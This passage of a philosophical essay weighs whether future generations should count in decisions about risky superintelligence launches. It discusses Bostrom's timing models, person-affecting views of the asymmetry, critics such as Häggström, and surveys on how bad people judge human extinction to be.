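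Thomas accepts the circle and borrows a method that Markus Schulze devised for elections with the same problem. The method follows chains of pairwise wins from one option to another and counts each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. An option is permissible if no other option has a stronger chain to it than it has back to that option. Here options 1 and 3 are permissible, and option 2 is not, because the case for moving from 2 to 3 is much stronger than any case for moving back. Frick responds to the same kind of puzzle by arguing that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what else is available.

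These replies protect the living only on the hard form. The soft form accepts some of what Broome complained about, as Pummer seems willing to do. He finds it plausible that we may perform an act that would very probably lead to 10²⁰ happy people, even if that means failing to save 100 living people. Melinda Roberts, by contrast, holds that we ought to feed a starving child instead of creating a happy one. Thomas sees the appeal of her verdict but does not choose between the two forms, partly because it is puzzling that good lives could excuse creating Abel but not making Adam slightly worse off.

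The choice between the hard and soft forms matters a great deal in the original launch case, where the living stand to gain from a launch. If all future lives would be good, the hard form requires us to launch, since no unborn person has a claim against it. The soft form permits but doesn't require delay if there would be more than 16 billion future lives. So the hard form protects the living from the angels of the miserable, but it also obliges them to take a 10% risk of extinction for longer lives.

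### Misery that someone could prevent

One could object that the angels are asking for the wrong thing. A woman who lives in agony because her government tortures dissidents has a claim to a better government, and preventing her birth would be a strange way to meet that claim. Perhaps a bad life should give someone a claim only if people could prevent the misery while still letting her exist. If most misery comes from poverty, violence and curable disease, most of the votes for extinction would then become votes for something else.

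But it would also exclude a child with an incurable and agonising condition, whose case is the clearest reason to think bad lives matter. If she keeps her claim, her angel still votes for extinction. With 100 trillion future people, a condition affecting one birth in 25,000 would be enough to defeat the living.

It is also unclear who has to be able to prevent the misery. People in 2150 could decide not to torture anyone, but we can't decide that for them. If we can predict that they will torture people whatever we do now, our choice is between a future with torture and a smaller chance of any future, as it would be if the suffering were incurable. We could hold the torturers alone responsible, which would be a good reason not to blame the living for surviving. But the victims' stakes would be just as large, because the size of a stake depends on how a person's life goes, not on who is to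 blame.

### A better future or none

An angel who votes for launch over delay need not prefer extinction to every other option. Suppose the living could delay and also make reforms that would leave 1 billion people miserable instead of 5 billion, giving the other 4 billion lives worth 80. The reforms would take one expected year from each living person, or 8 billion years in total. Those 4 billion people would gain 158.4 expected units each, or about 634 billion in total, so delay with reforms easily beats delay without them. It also beats launch without reforms.

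The harder comparison is between delaying and launching when both include the reforms. The living again cast 28.8 billion votes for delay, and the angels of the remaining 1 billion miserable people cast 7.2 billion for launch, so humanity takes the safer option. But if the reforms had left 4.5 billion people miserable, the launch would have won. Claims against bad lives give us reason to improve the future, but also reason to end it if any misery remains. In a future of 100 trillion people, reformers would have to reduce miserable lives to fewer than one in 25,000 before the strong form stopped favoring the launch.

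Thomas's theories, which let good lives offset bad ones, give a more hopeful result. In his example, the future will probably be great, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a drab future. The drab future has as many people as the great one, but their lives are barely worth living on average, and some are bad. We could either remove the risk of extinction or replace the drab future with a great one, and either choice would burden the living equally. He assumes that the bad lives matter more in expectation than this burden, and that the drab future and its replacement would contain different people.

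The verdicts also depend on whether the asymmetry is narrow or wide. If we are going to create one of two possible people, a wide asymmetry requires us to create the happier one, as Parfit thought we should, while a narrow asymmetry doesn't.

| Form of the asymmetry | Status quo or no extinction risk? | Permissible when all three are available |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and soft | Either | Removing extinction risk or improving the drab future |
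| Narrow and hard | Status quo | Improving the drab future |
| Wide and hard | Status quo | Improving the drab future |
| Wide and soft | Either | Removing extinction risk or improving the drab future |

None of the four requires us to remove the risk of extinction, and Thomas thinks it would be difficult to change the case so that any of them did. But all four rule out the status quo, because the bad lives in the drab future give us a strong reason to improve that future. Thomas concludes that many versions of the asymmetry would require living people to make sacrifices so that future bad lives are fewer and less bad.

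This offers less protection against a permanent loss of human control, where a launch brings people with lives worth 30 units instead of different people with lives worth 80. On a narrow form, the people born after the launch have no claim against it, because their lives are good. If the form is also hard, the living ought to launch for the sake of their own extra years. If it is soft, the better lives that would follow a delay make delaying permissible but not required. On a wide form, the 50-unit difference counts as if the same people would lose it, so we ought to delay.

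Pummer's theory is narrow, but he thinks it matters why the lives are worse. People under the control of AI systems would have a complaint if they suffered more than the people they replaced. If both groups suffered equally, there would still be a reason to prefer the delay, because the greater happiness of the people born after it would cancel part of the claim against creating them. Creating the less happy people would be permissible only if nobody in either group suffered.

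In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that neither form is tenable. His objection applies to any theory on which we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives. In one of his cases, every narrow theory has at least one implausible implication, and another case causes trouble for every wide theory. If he is right, good lives must count for more than the strong form allows. Thornley thinks individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of human extinction this century.

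## How much AI extinction risk would the living accept if only their stakes counted?

If a person loses nothing by never existing, only people alive now, and the few who will be born whatever we decide, have a stake in preventing human extinction. In the invented launch case, these people accepted a 10% risk of extinction in exchange for 20 extra years of life each. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the worry that AI could end humanity, asks how much risk people should accept for a larger benefit. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves possible future people for later work.

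He objects to comparing the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but the living will die within decades if they decline to build superintelligence, and about 170,000 already die every day. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation.

### Where the 97% comes from

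Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, he assumes the average living person has 40 more years to live, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

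If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, each person's expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected without a launch whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At Irving's estimate of 50%, a launch would give each person 700 expected years. Of the individual estimates given earlier, only Yampolskiy's 99.9% is too high for a launch to raise life expectancy.

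When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He told one of them that calling a 97% risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that, under his assumptions, building superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. It leaves out how much people value their extra years and how the gains are shared.

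The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, as in the invented launch case, the limit would be 33%. The result also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. Suppose that only one person in a hundred did, and that a launch carried a 20% risk of extinction. Those 80 million people would gain 1,080 expected years each, or 86.4 billion in total, and the other 7.92 billion would lose 8 each, or 63.4 billion in total. If votes were weighted by stakes, the launch would win even though 99% of people voted against it. So the stakes-proportional principle doesn't protect most of the living from a gamble if a few stand to gain enough.

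### Waiting for a safer launch

The living could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk from launching falls by a fixed percentage every year. Meanwhile, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life.

Suppose the extinction risk from launching AI is 20% and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting a year cuts it by about 2 percentage points. But a person also has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, and an 80% chance that the launch would have gone well, so waiting gives her a 2% chance of missing a good launch. The two effects nearly cancel, so she should be almost indifferent about waiting.

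Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (0.025), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (0.0007), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk is no greater than (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). The *m*₁ in the numerator accounts for the value of a year lived while waiting, which is about one 1,400th of life expectancy after a successful launch.

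| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is no higher than | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If safety research makes little progress, people die during the wait and the risk barely falls. If it moves very fast, a short wait is enough. The best wait for the living is longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. For example, if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, their best choice is to wait 35.5 years.

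One LessWrong reader asked whether people who followed this rule would ever launch, since the people alive next year would also have about 40 years left and want to wait. They would eventually launch, because the limit stays the same while the risk falls towards it. Bostrom worries that launch could be postponed endlessly for a different reason. If the people with influence are always neither very old nor very sick, waiting may suit them every time the question comes up.

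This model also shows how far the interests of the living diverge from those of the unborn. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the living do best to launch after eight months, when the risk is 18.6%. After 20 years it would be 2.4%, but waiting that long would lose each living person about 277 expected years, or 2.2 trillion years across 8 billion people. If the unborn also counted and would live for 80 years each, their total gain from the wait would exceed that loss once there were more than about 170 billion of them. If they too would live for 1,400 years, about 10 billion would be enough.

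### What the extra years are worth

People often care less about the distant future than about the next few years. If a person discounts each year of her life by 3% relative to the year before, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years to her now, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. Launching is then better for her than not launching only if the risk is below 44%.

Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch could be better as well as longer, and that extra years could matter less to someone who already has many. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Following estimates from health economics, he assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, so a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much. The table adds these assumptions one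 at a time and sets safety progress to zero throughout.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, each counting equally | 97% |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 44% |
| Plus life being twice as good afterwards | 72% |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 61% |

The highest risk the living would accept ranges from 56% to 66% for the powers Bostrom takes from published studies, 0.65 to 0.85. With a power of 0.2, it would fall to about 23%. So the living would turn down a 25% risk only if they were far more reluctant to gamble with their lives than those studies found. But the studies asked people about ordinary lifespans, and applying their answers to lives of 1,400 years is a big step.

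People would sometimes do better to wait, however good life after an AI launch might be. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and people discount the future at 3%, even an infinitely good life afterwards would not justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%. A better life after launch makes launching more attractive, but it also makes it more important that the launch succeeds.

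### The old, the sick and the young

The average person in these models has 40 years left, but people differ greatly. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula then implies that someone whose yearly chance of dying gives her 10 more years on average does best if the launch comes after about four months, while someone with 60 years left does best if it comes after nearly 13 years. A vote among the living about when to launch would therefore divide them, partly by age.

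Bostrom thinks that the poor and the miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worse off, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's function *f* allows, therefore makes the best date for the living as a whole earlier. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have a lower average remaining life expectancy than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average, so their youth does not imply that they would prefer to wait.

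How much earlier the date moves depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom rejects the view that young people are worse off because they have had fewer years of life so far, a view that would favor waiting. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because of having lived for less time.

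Another view is that about 70 years make a full life, and that further years add little. The old would then have almost nothing to gain from a longer life, the young would have a lot to lose from an early launch, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but not how much a healthy 300-year-old would value another century.

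### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. He expects it to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that.

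If the risk starts at 20%, it would be about 10.5% after 1.3 years and 8.1% after five more years. On his assumptions about discounting, quality and risk aversion, the living do best to launch after 1.3 years, because waiting five more years would reduce the risk by only 2.4 points and many people would die in the meantime.

This also gives them a reason to hurry beforehand. If the system were five years away and the living could have it at once, they would do best to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. At an initial risk of 80%, though, they would do better to let development take its normal course and then pause for two or three years. Bostrom sums up the approach of moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before full deployment, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

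The second half of the slogan is harder to follow than the first, because a company that has raced to build a superintelligence has to be willing to hold it back while competitors catch up. Bostrom would most like the leading developer to give up some of its lead for extra precautions, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. He also models safety tests that riskier systems fail more often, and says their value depends on whether decision-makers act on the results.

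He is more worried about pauses imposed by governments. An early pause could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, and a strictly enforced global ban could become permanent. These are reasons to be careful about how to pause, but they don't show that racing is safer, since governments and militaries can also misuse a system that arrives sooner.

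### Why others reach more cautious answers

The economist Chad Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) examines a similar trade-off. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

For example, suppose AI makes everyone's income grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. Suppose a year of life is currently worth six times a person's annual consumption. The planner should stop the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

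| How welfare rises with income | When to stop | Income by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | After 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | After 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |

In the second row, no amount of growth could raise welfare by more than a sixth, so even infinite wealth would not be worth a risk above about 14%. Jones's earlier paper *Life and Growth* (2016) argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so it can be best for a rich society to restrain growth to stay safer.

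Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income. Someone who already has a comfortable income may have little use for ten times as much money, but she could still enjoy another healthy century. Bostrom reports that the risk worth taking rises greatly when Jones assumes that AI can also reduce mortality. Much of the disagreement between cautious and impatient economists is therefore about whether AI will mainly raise incomes or extend lives.

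In this simplified version, counting future generations wouldn't change the answer, because they would enjoy the higher income too, and their gains and losses would grow in proportion to everyone else's. In the invented launch case, only the living gained from an early launch. The interests of future people therefore conflict with those of the living when the benefits of an early launch go mainly to people who would otherwise die before a safer one.

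In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing disasters from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of Bostrom's. They say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to decide how much to spend on saving lives, supports this spending without any appeal to future generations. They also think this approach suits a democracy better than the longtermist argument, which would justify extreme sacrifices by the living.

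A programme that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 340,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. At $10 million per life, that would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alone, even if nobody cared about anyone born later.

This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, since spending money on safety doesn't have to delay the launch. His assumptions strengthen the case for spending it. If people have 40 years left, cutting the risk by one percentage point gives each of them an extra 0.4 expected years. If a successful launch would give them 1,400 years, the same cut adds 14. Anyone who accepts the larger figure should want to spend far more on making the launch succeed.

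If superintelligence is delayed, some people will die before it arrives, and the more it would have offered them, the more they lose. On Bostrom's simplest timing model, when the extinction risk is 20%, a one-year delay has to cut that risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile for the living. If superintelligence offered them no extra years of life and nothing else of value, they would lose nothing by waiting, and any reduction in the risk would justify the delay.

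The case for waiting also depends on how much safer a delay would make AI, and nobody has a good estimate of that. If research cut the risk by 5% a year instead of 10%, the living would do best to launch at a risk of 32% instead of 19%. If a pause pushed development into secret programmes or let computing power build up and enable a sudden leap, the risk might not fall at all.

### Consent, children and indifference to extinction

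The mathematician Olle Häggström admires Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk and was shocked by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he complains that Bostrom has "not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. In the surgery analogy, the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the trade-offs can inform her choice. He says we can study how different choices would affect people's interests without settling who ought to choose. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that fall short of full legitimacy, so he thinks the main question may be how people can nudge it.

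This is a fair defence of the analysis, but the surgery analogy better supports Häggström. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. Building superintelligence would be like a single operation on 8 billion patients, none of whom could opt out. The stakes-proportional principle also supports him, since it lets each person decide how to vote.

Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models assume. He thinks an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject the whole idea rather than name 20% or even 1%. Defenders of the models could say that she doesn't understand her own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes exposing people to a 95% risk of death for their own good. Bostrom's models favor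 an immediate launch at that level of risk if safety research makes no progress and people don't discount the future.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agrees that concern for children and grandchildren favors a later launch. But young people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait as long, so he thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out.

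That may be right for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover a 25-year-old woman who hopes to have children and grandchildren. Extinction would defeat that hope, and the loss would be hers, so it belongs in a calculation that counts only living people. Bostrom accepts that people may have preferences about future generations, but he leaves these to the analysis he has postponed.

Even a little concern for future generations makes a large difference. Another LessWrong reader tested the simplest timing model by supposing that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so people can make later generations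 much safer by giving up a modest share of their own life expectancy.

The harshest critics object to the person-affecting view itself. One commenter compared it to the outlook of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care whom he kills, and argued that under it, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality. Suppose that chemists in 1700 had found a process with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. Anyone with 40 years left would have gained 30 expected years by agreeing to it, but almost certainly none of the people born since would have lived.

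Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where different theories bargain, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies. He also says governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Häggström still objects, calling the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and holding Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

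A further objection applies even if only the living count. Bostrom says in a footnote that we can read the risk of extinction as the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then be about as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. A LessWrong reader thinks almost everybody would find the first option horrifying, and that the second is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because nobody would be left to rebuild.

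Bostrom answers that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He also notes that killing some people for certain leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some consider bad in itself. Both replies show that total life expectancy can't be all that matters to the living. The second is also a little awkward, because that inequality would be avoided if everyone died together.

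### Does the case for delay need future people?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on counting people who don't exist yet. A delay postpones medical advances, so some living people die who could have been saved. Supporters of delay usually treat these deaths as negligible next to the value of all future generations, but they are no longer negligible if only the living count.

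*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares the total view, a special concern for preserving the human species, and concern for people alive today. Barnett finds that a long delay to AI looks clearly good only if preserving the species has special value, an idea he finds unconvincing. In his view, the total view doesn't clearly favor delay, because any conscious AI systems that replaced humanity would count too. Supporters of delay must therefore assume that human lives matter more than AI lives, as well as that future people count.

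Barnett is right that the strongest arguments for waiting many decades rely on future people, but he goes too far if he means that the living have no reason of their own to wait. Bostrom's simplest timing model counts only the living and assumes that AI would give them a life expectancy of 1,400 years if it goes well. If the extinction risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, they do best to wait 9.4 years, or 11.3 years if they discount the future by 3% a year. They have even less reason to hurry if they expect little from AI beyond higher incomes.

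At a 10% risk, which Hubinger regards as a minimum, the same model favors an immediate launch with or without the discount. The living would then prefer a delay only if they stood to gain less, were more averse to gambling with their lives, or cared at least somewhat about later generations. Many of them seem to want humanity to continue after they die, but Bostrom's models give that wish no weight.

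## Are future generations owed a say, or only concern?

People may have good reasons to want humanity to outlast them, but a reason to prevent extinction isn't automatically a reason to give unborn people power over the decision. A town council, for example, can have excellent reasons to preserve a medieval bridge even though the bridge has no claim to a vote.

Decision-makers owe a person concern if they must take her interests into account. They owe her a say if she or her proxy must have some power over the outcome. Suppose a ruler weighed everyone's interests correctly and then decided alone. She would have shown everyone proper concern, but anyone with a right to a say could still complain.

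### What extinction takes besides lives

Everyone alive today will die even if humanity survives, and many will die horribly or too early. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference seems to be that other people will outlive them if humanity goes on. Philosophers disagree about why that matters. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts their positions into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so an AI system killing everyone would be exactly as bad as 8.3 billion killings. On a further-loss view, the end of humanity is bad in addition to the deaths. A pro-extinctionist, such as Benatar, thinks it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

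The total view is a further-loss view, because it counts the welfare of everyone who would have lived. Someone who thinks nobody can lose anything by never existing needs a different account of the loss. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. The first, a reason to maximize the number of happy lives, conflicts with his defence of the asymmetry. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable as an end and not only for what it produces. Frick likens it in this respect to natural wonders and great works of art.

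People who value tigers want the species to survive, but they don't necessarily want as many tigers as possible. If humanity's value works the same way, a population of 100 million could preserve it about as well as one of 10 billion, and the 100 trillion possible lives that dominate a vote weighted by stakes lose their importance. But because humanity's final value isn't measured in years, it is hard to tell whether Frick's reason to protect it outweighs the extra years that living people would gain in the launch case.

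It is also unclear what has to survive. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the constitution and value of humanity, suggests that people, when pressed, rarely think humanity is simply all living humans and instead treat it more like a corporate entity that is independent of its members. On that view, AI systems that inherited our languages, sciences and arts might preserve some of humanity's value after the last human died. Humans could also survive under permanent AI control while much of what made humanity valuable disappeared.

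The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what living people care about. In his doomsday scenario, you will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that many of your activities would seem pointless, including some whose benefits you never expected to see, such as the search for a cancer cure. He concludes in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that the prospect of humanity's imminent disappearance poses a far greater threat to our ability to lead lives we value than the prospect of our own death does. He thinks humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in that specific sense.

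If Scheffler is right, extinction threatens something the living have now, and Bostrom was wrong to leave it out of his models. But Scheffler's argument depends on people knowing that the end is coming. If an AI system killed everyone without warning, nobody would spend years living without a sense of purpose. The loss would fall on people who had expected the catastrophe, and its size would depend on how strongly they expected it. His argument also rests on a guess about how people would react to certain extinction, and they may react differently to a 10% chance of it.

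In a paper for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Toby Handfield also holds that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He argues that impartial reasons may favor survival for a while but will probably end up favoring extinction. Our descendants could then face a conflict between what they owe the people and projects they love and what would be best impartially. On this account, a couple's wish for their grandchildren to grow up is a stronger reason to avoid extinction than any calculation about distant centuries.

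### What each person could object to

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives a stricter account of what would make causing extinction wrong. As Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, summarise it, a moral principle is sound only if we can justify it to each person. We test a principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, applies this test to four possible reasons against extinction:

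1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that contractualists can admit only the last two. On this approach, a principle that allows someone never to be born does not wrong that person, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any particular person. But someone could reject a principle because of the pain, death or trauma it would cause them. Scheffler's loss of purpose could presumably count as a trauma, because particular living people would suffer it.

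How humanity ends therefore matters a great deal. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody minded the consequences, it is hard to see who could object on the two grounds that Finneron-Burns accepts. But if a company launched an AI system that killed everyone, all 8.3 billion victims could object. Limiting objections to these grounds doesn't weaken the case against risking people's lives without their consent.

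Beard and Kaczmarek criticise both Finneron-Burns and Frick for assuming that never existing cannot harm merely possible people. If we reject that assumption, the unborn are again among those who could object. Frick and Finneron-Burns also disagree, since Frick appeals to the loss of something valuable for its own sake, which resembles the reason Finneron-Burns excludes. Frick's defenders could answer that contractualism covers only what people owe one another, and that we can have reason to protect valuable things without owing it to anyone.

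All of these reasons can influence living decision-makers. A shareholder who accepts Frick's view may vote against a launch that would enrich her, and a voter who accepts Scheffler's may realize that he has more at stake than his remaining years. If the loss Scheffler describes is about equally large for everyone alive, it raises all their stakes without much changing their shares of the vote. But these reasons don't add anyone to the electorate. The woman of 2150 benefits if the living act on them, and she has no complaint about power if the living ignore them, because none of these reasons concerns a loss of hers.

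### How bad people think extinction would be

If the unborn depend on the concern of the living, it matters how much the living care. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 78% of 183 Americans surveyed said human extinction would be bad. It then tests whether people think extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that nearly caused it.

The researchers adapted a comparison by Parfit, whose version included a nuclear war that killed 99% of people. They lowered the figure to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the gap was bigger between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted anyone who chose the last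 two as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Someone who counts only deaths should say that the gap between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people is four times as large as the gap between killing 80% and killing everyone. Someone who holds the total view should usually disagree. If each victim loses 40 years of life and each future person would live for 80, the second gap is larger once the survivors would have more than about 2.5 billion descendants, ignoring births lost during the recovery.

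British and American participants were randomly assigned to read either a plain version or one of four variations. In the first variation, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In the second, it sterilised people without killing them. The third reminded participants that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population but not from extinction. The fourth said that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. Oxford students, and people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, saw only the plain version or the utopian one.

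| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Each figure is the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who gave the expected ranking, as most people in every group did. The British sample had 1,251 people, the American sample 855 and the student sample 196. The 71 people focused on existential risk were recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, so their answers mainly show that the question identifies people who already hold Parfit's view.

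Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it. The zebra and reminder versions support this in both countries, but the sterilisation version had a clear effect only in Britain. In the American sample, its difference from the plain version fell just short of statistical significance. Sterilisation kills nobody, yet most participants in both countries thought that sterilising 80% of people was a bigger step than then sterilising the rest. Childlessness for billions of living people may have seemed worse to them than the absence of later generations.

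The utopian version produced majorities in every group, but it is hard to tell why. It described future people as much happier, which would matter on the total view, and extinction as destroying all human knowledge and culture for good, which would matter to someone who agrees with Frick. In the first study, participants were close to neutral on whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. Those who thought it did were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad, so concern for possible people may explain part of the result.

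*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports later surveys in which 66% and 69% of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad. Very few said it would be good. Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between killing 80% and killing everyone, so the main evidence on whether people find extinction uniquely bad still comes from the 2019 experiments and the replications by the same team. When asked why extinction would be bad, participants gave the most weight to two reasons that go beyond the deaths, the loss of all human progress and the failure to protect future generations, and to the pain of those who would die.

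People can care about preventing extinction without making it their top priority. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, participants ranked eight issues, and on average extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median chance at which they would make it the top priority was 30%. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. A short course on weighing the size of a harm by its probability didn't lead people to give extinction higher priority. The surveys covered extinction from any cause and ran between 2022 and 2024, so attitudes to AI in particular may have changed since.

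### People who cannot take part

Future generations cannot vote, speak or negotiate, but other people could represent them. We already appoint people to act for newborn babies, who cannot take part in decisions either. When parents fight over custody, for example, a court can give the child a representative who argues only for the child. Even people who care deeply about future generations may think that a principle entitling them to a say seems to demand the impossible. The comparison with babies answers this objection more simply than Tännsjö's reply, which relies on the non-identity problem.

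The comparison with children supports less than it first seems to, because the treatment of children is a better precedent for giving future generations an advocate than for giving them 100 trillion votes. A child may grow up to accuse her representative of having failed her, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived in 2150 will never exist to do so. A child's representative also gets to know her, while a proxy for the unborn has to work from what people generally want. If never existing can be a loss at all, this isn't a great obstacle in the case of extinction, since a proxy can be fairly confident that people with good lives would be glad to have them. A child's representative in court makes arguments and may appeal, but parents do not usually cast extra votes for their children.

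On one influential version of the all-affected principle, a policy is valid only if everyone affected could rationally consent to it after taking part in the discussion. In *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, Fritsch (2023) argues that extending this principle to the unborn makes their agreement hypothetical and their participation "virtual". The unborn can't tell a proxy anything that would change her mind on their behalf. If the point of having a say is to govern oneself, as Angell and Huseby hold, a proxy can't do that for them.

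But a say can also stop people from being judges in their own cause. Fritsch reads Aristotle as holding that a monarch should hand over the office when he is a party to the dispute. In the launch case, the living would be deciding whether to take 20 extra years for themselves at the risk of nobody coming after them. An official who doesn't gain from the launch could check their reasoning even if she didn't know what any particular unborn person wanted. That is a good argument for a proxy, but its strength depends on how biased the living are, and a generation that gave future people's interests their full weight would not need one.

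### People who are not under our rule

The all-subjected principle gives a say to the people a decision binds. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report Ludvig Beckman's argument that the principle leaves out future people, because a present government cannot rule them. Later generations can repeal or amend the laws we pass. A tax rate set in 2026 doesn't bind anyone in 2150, because the parliament of 2150 could have changed it.

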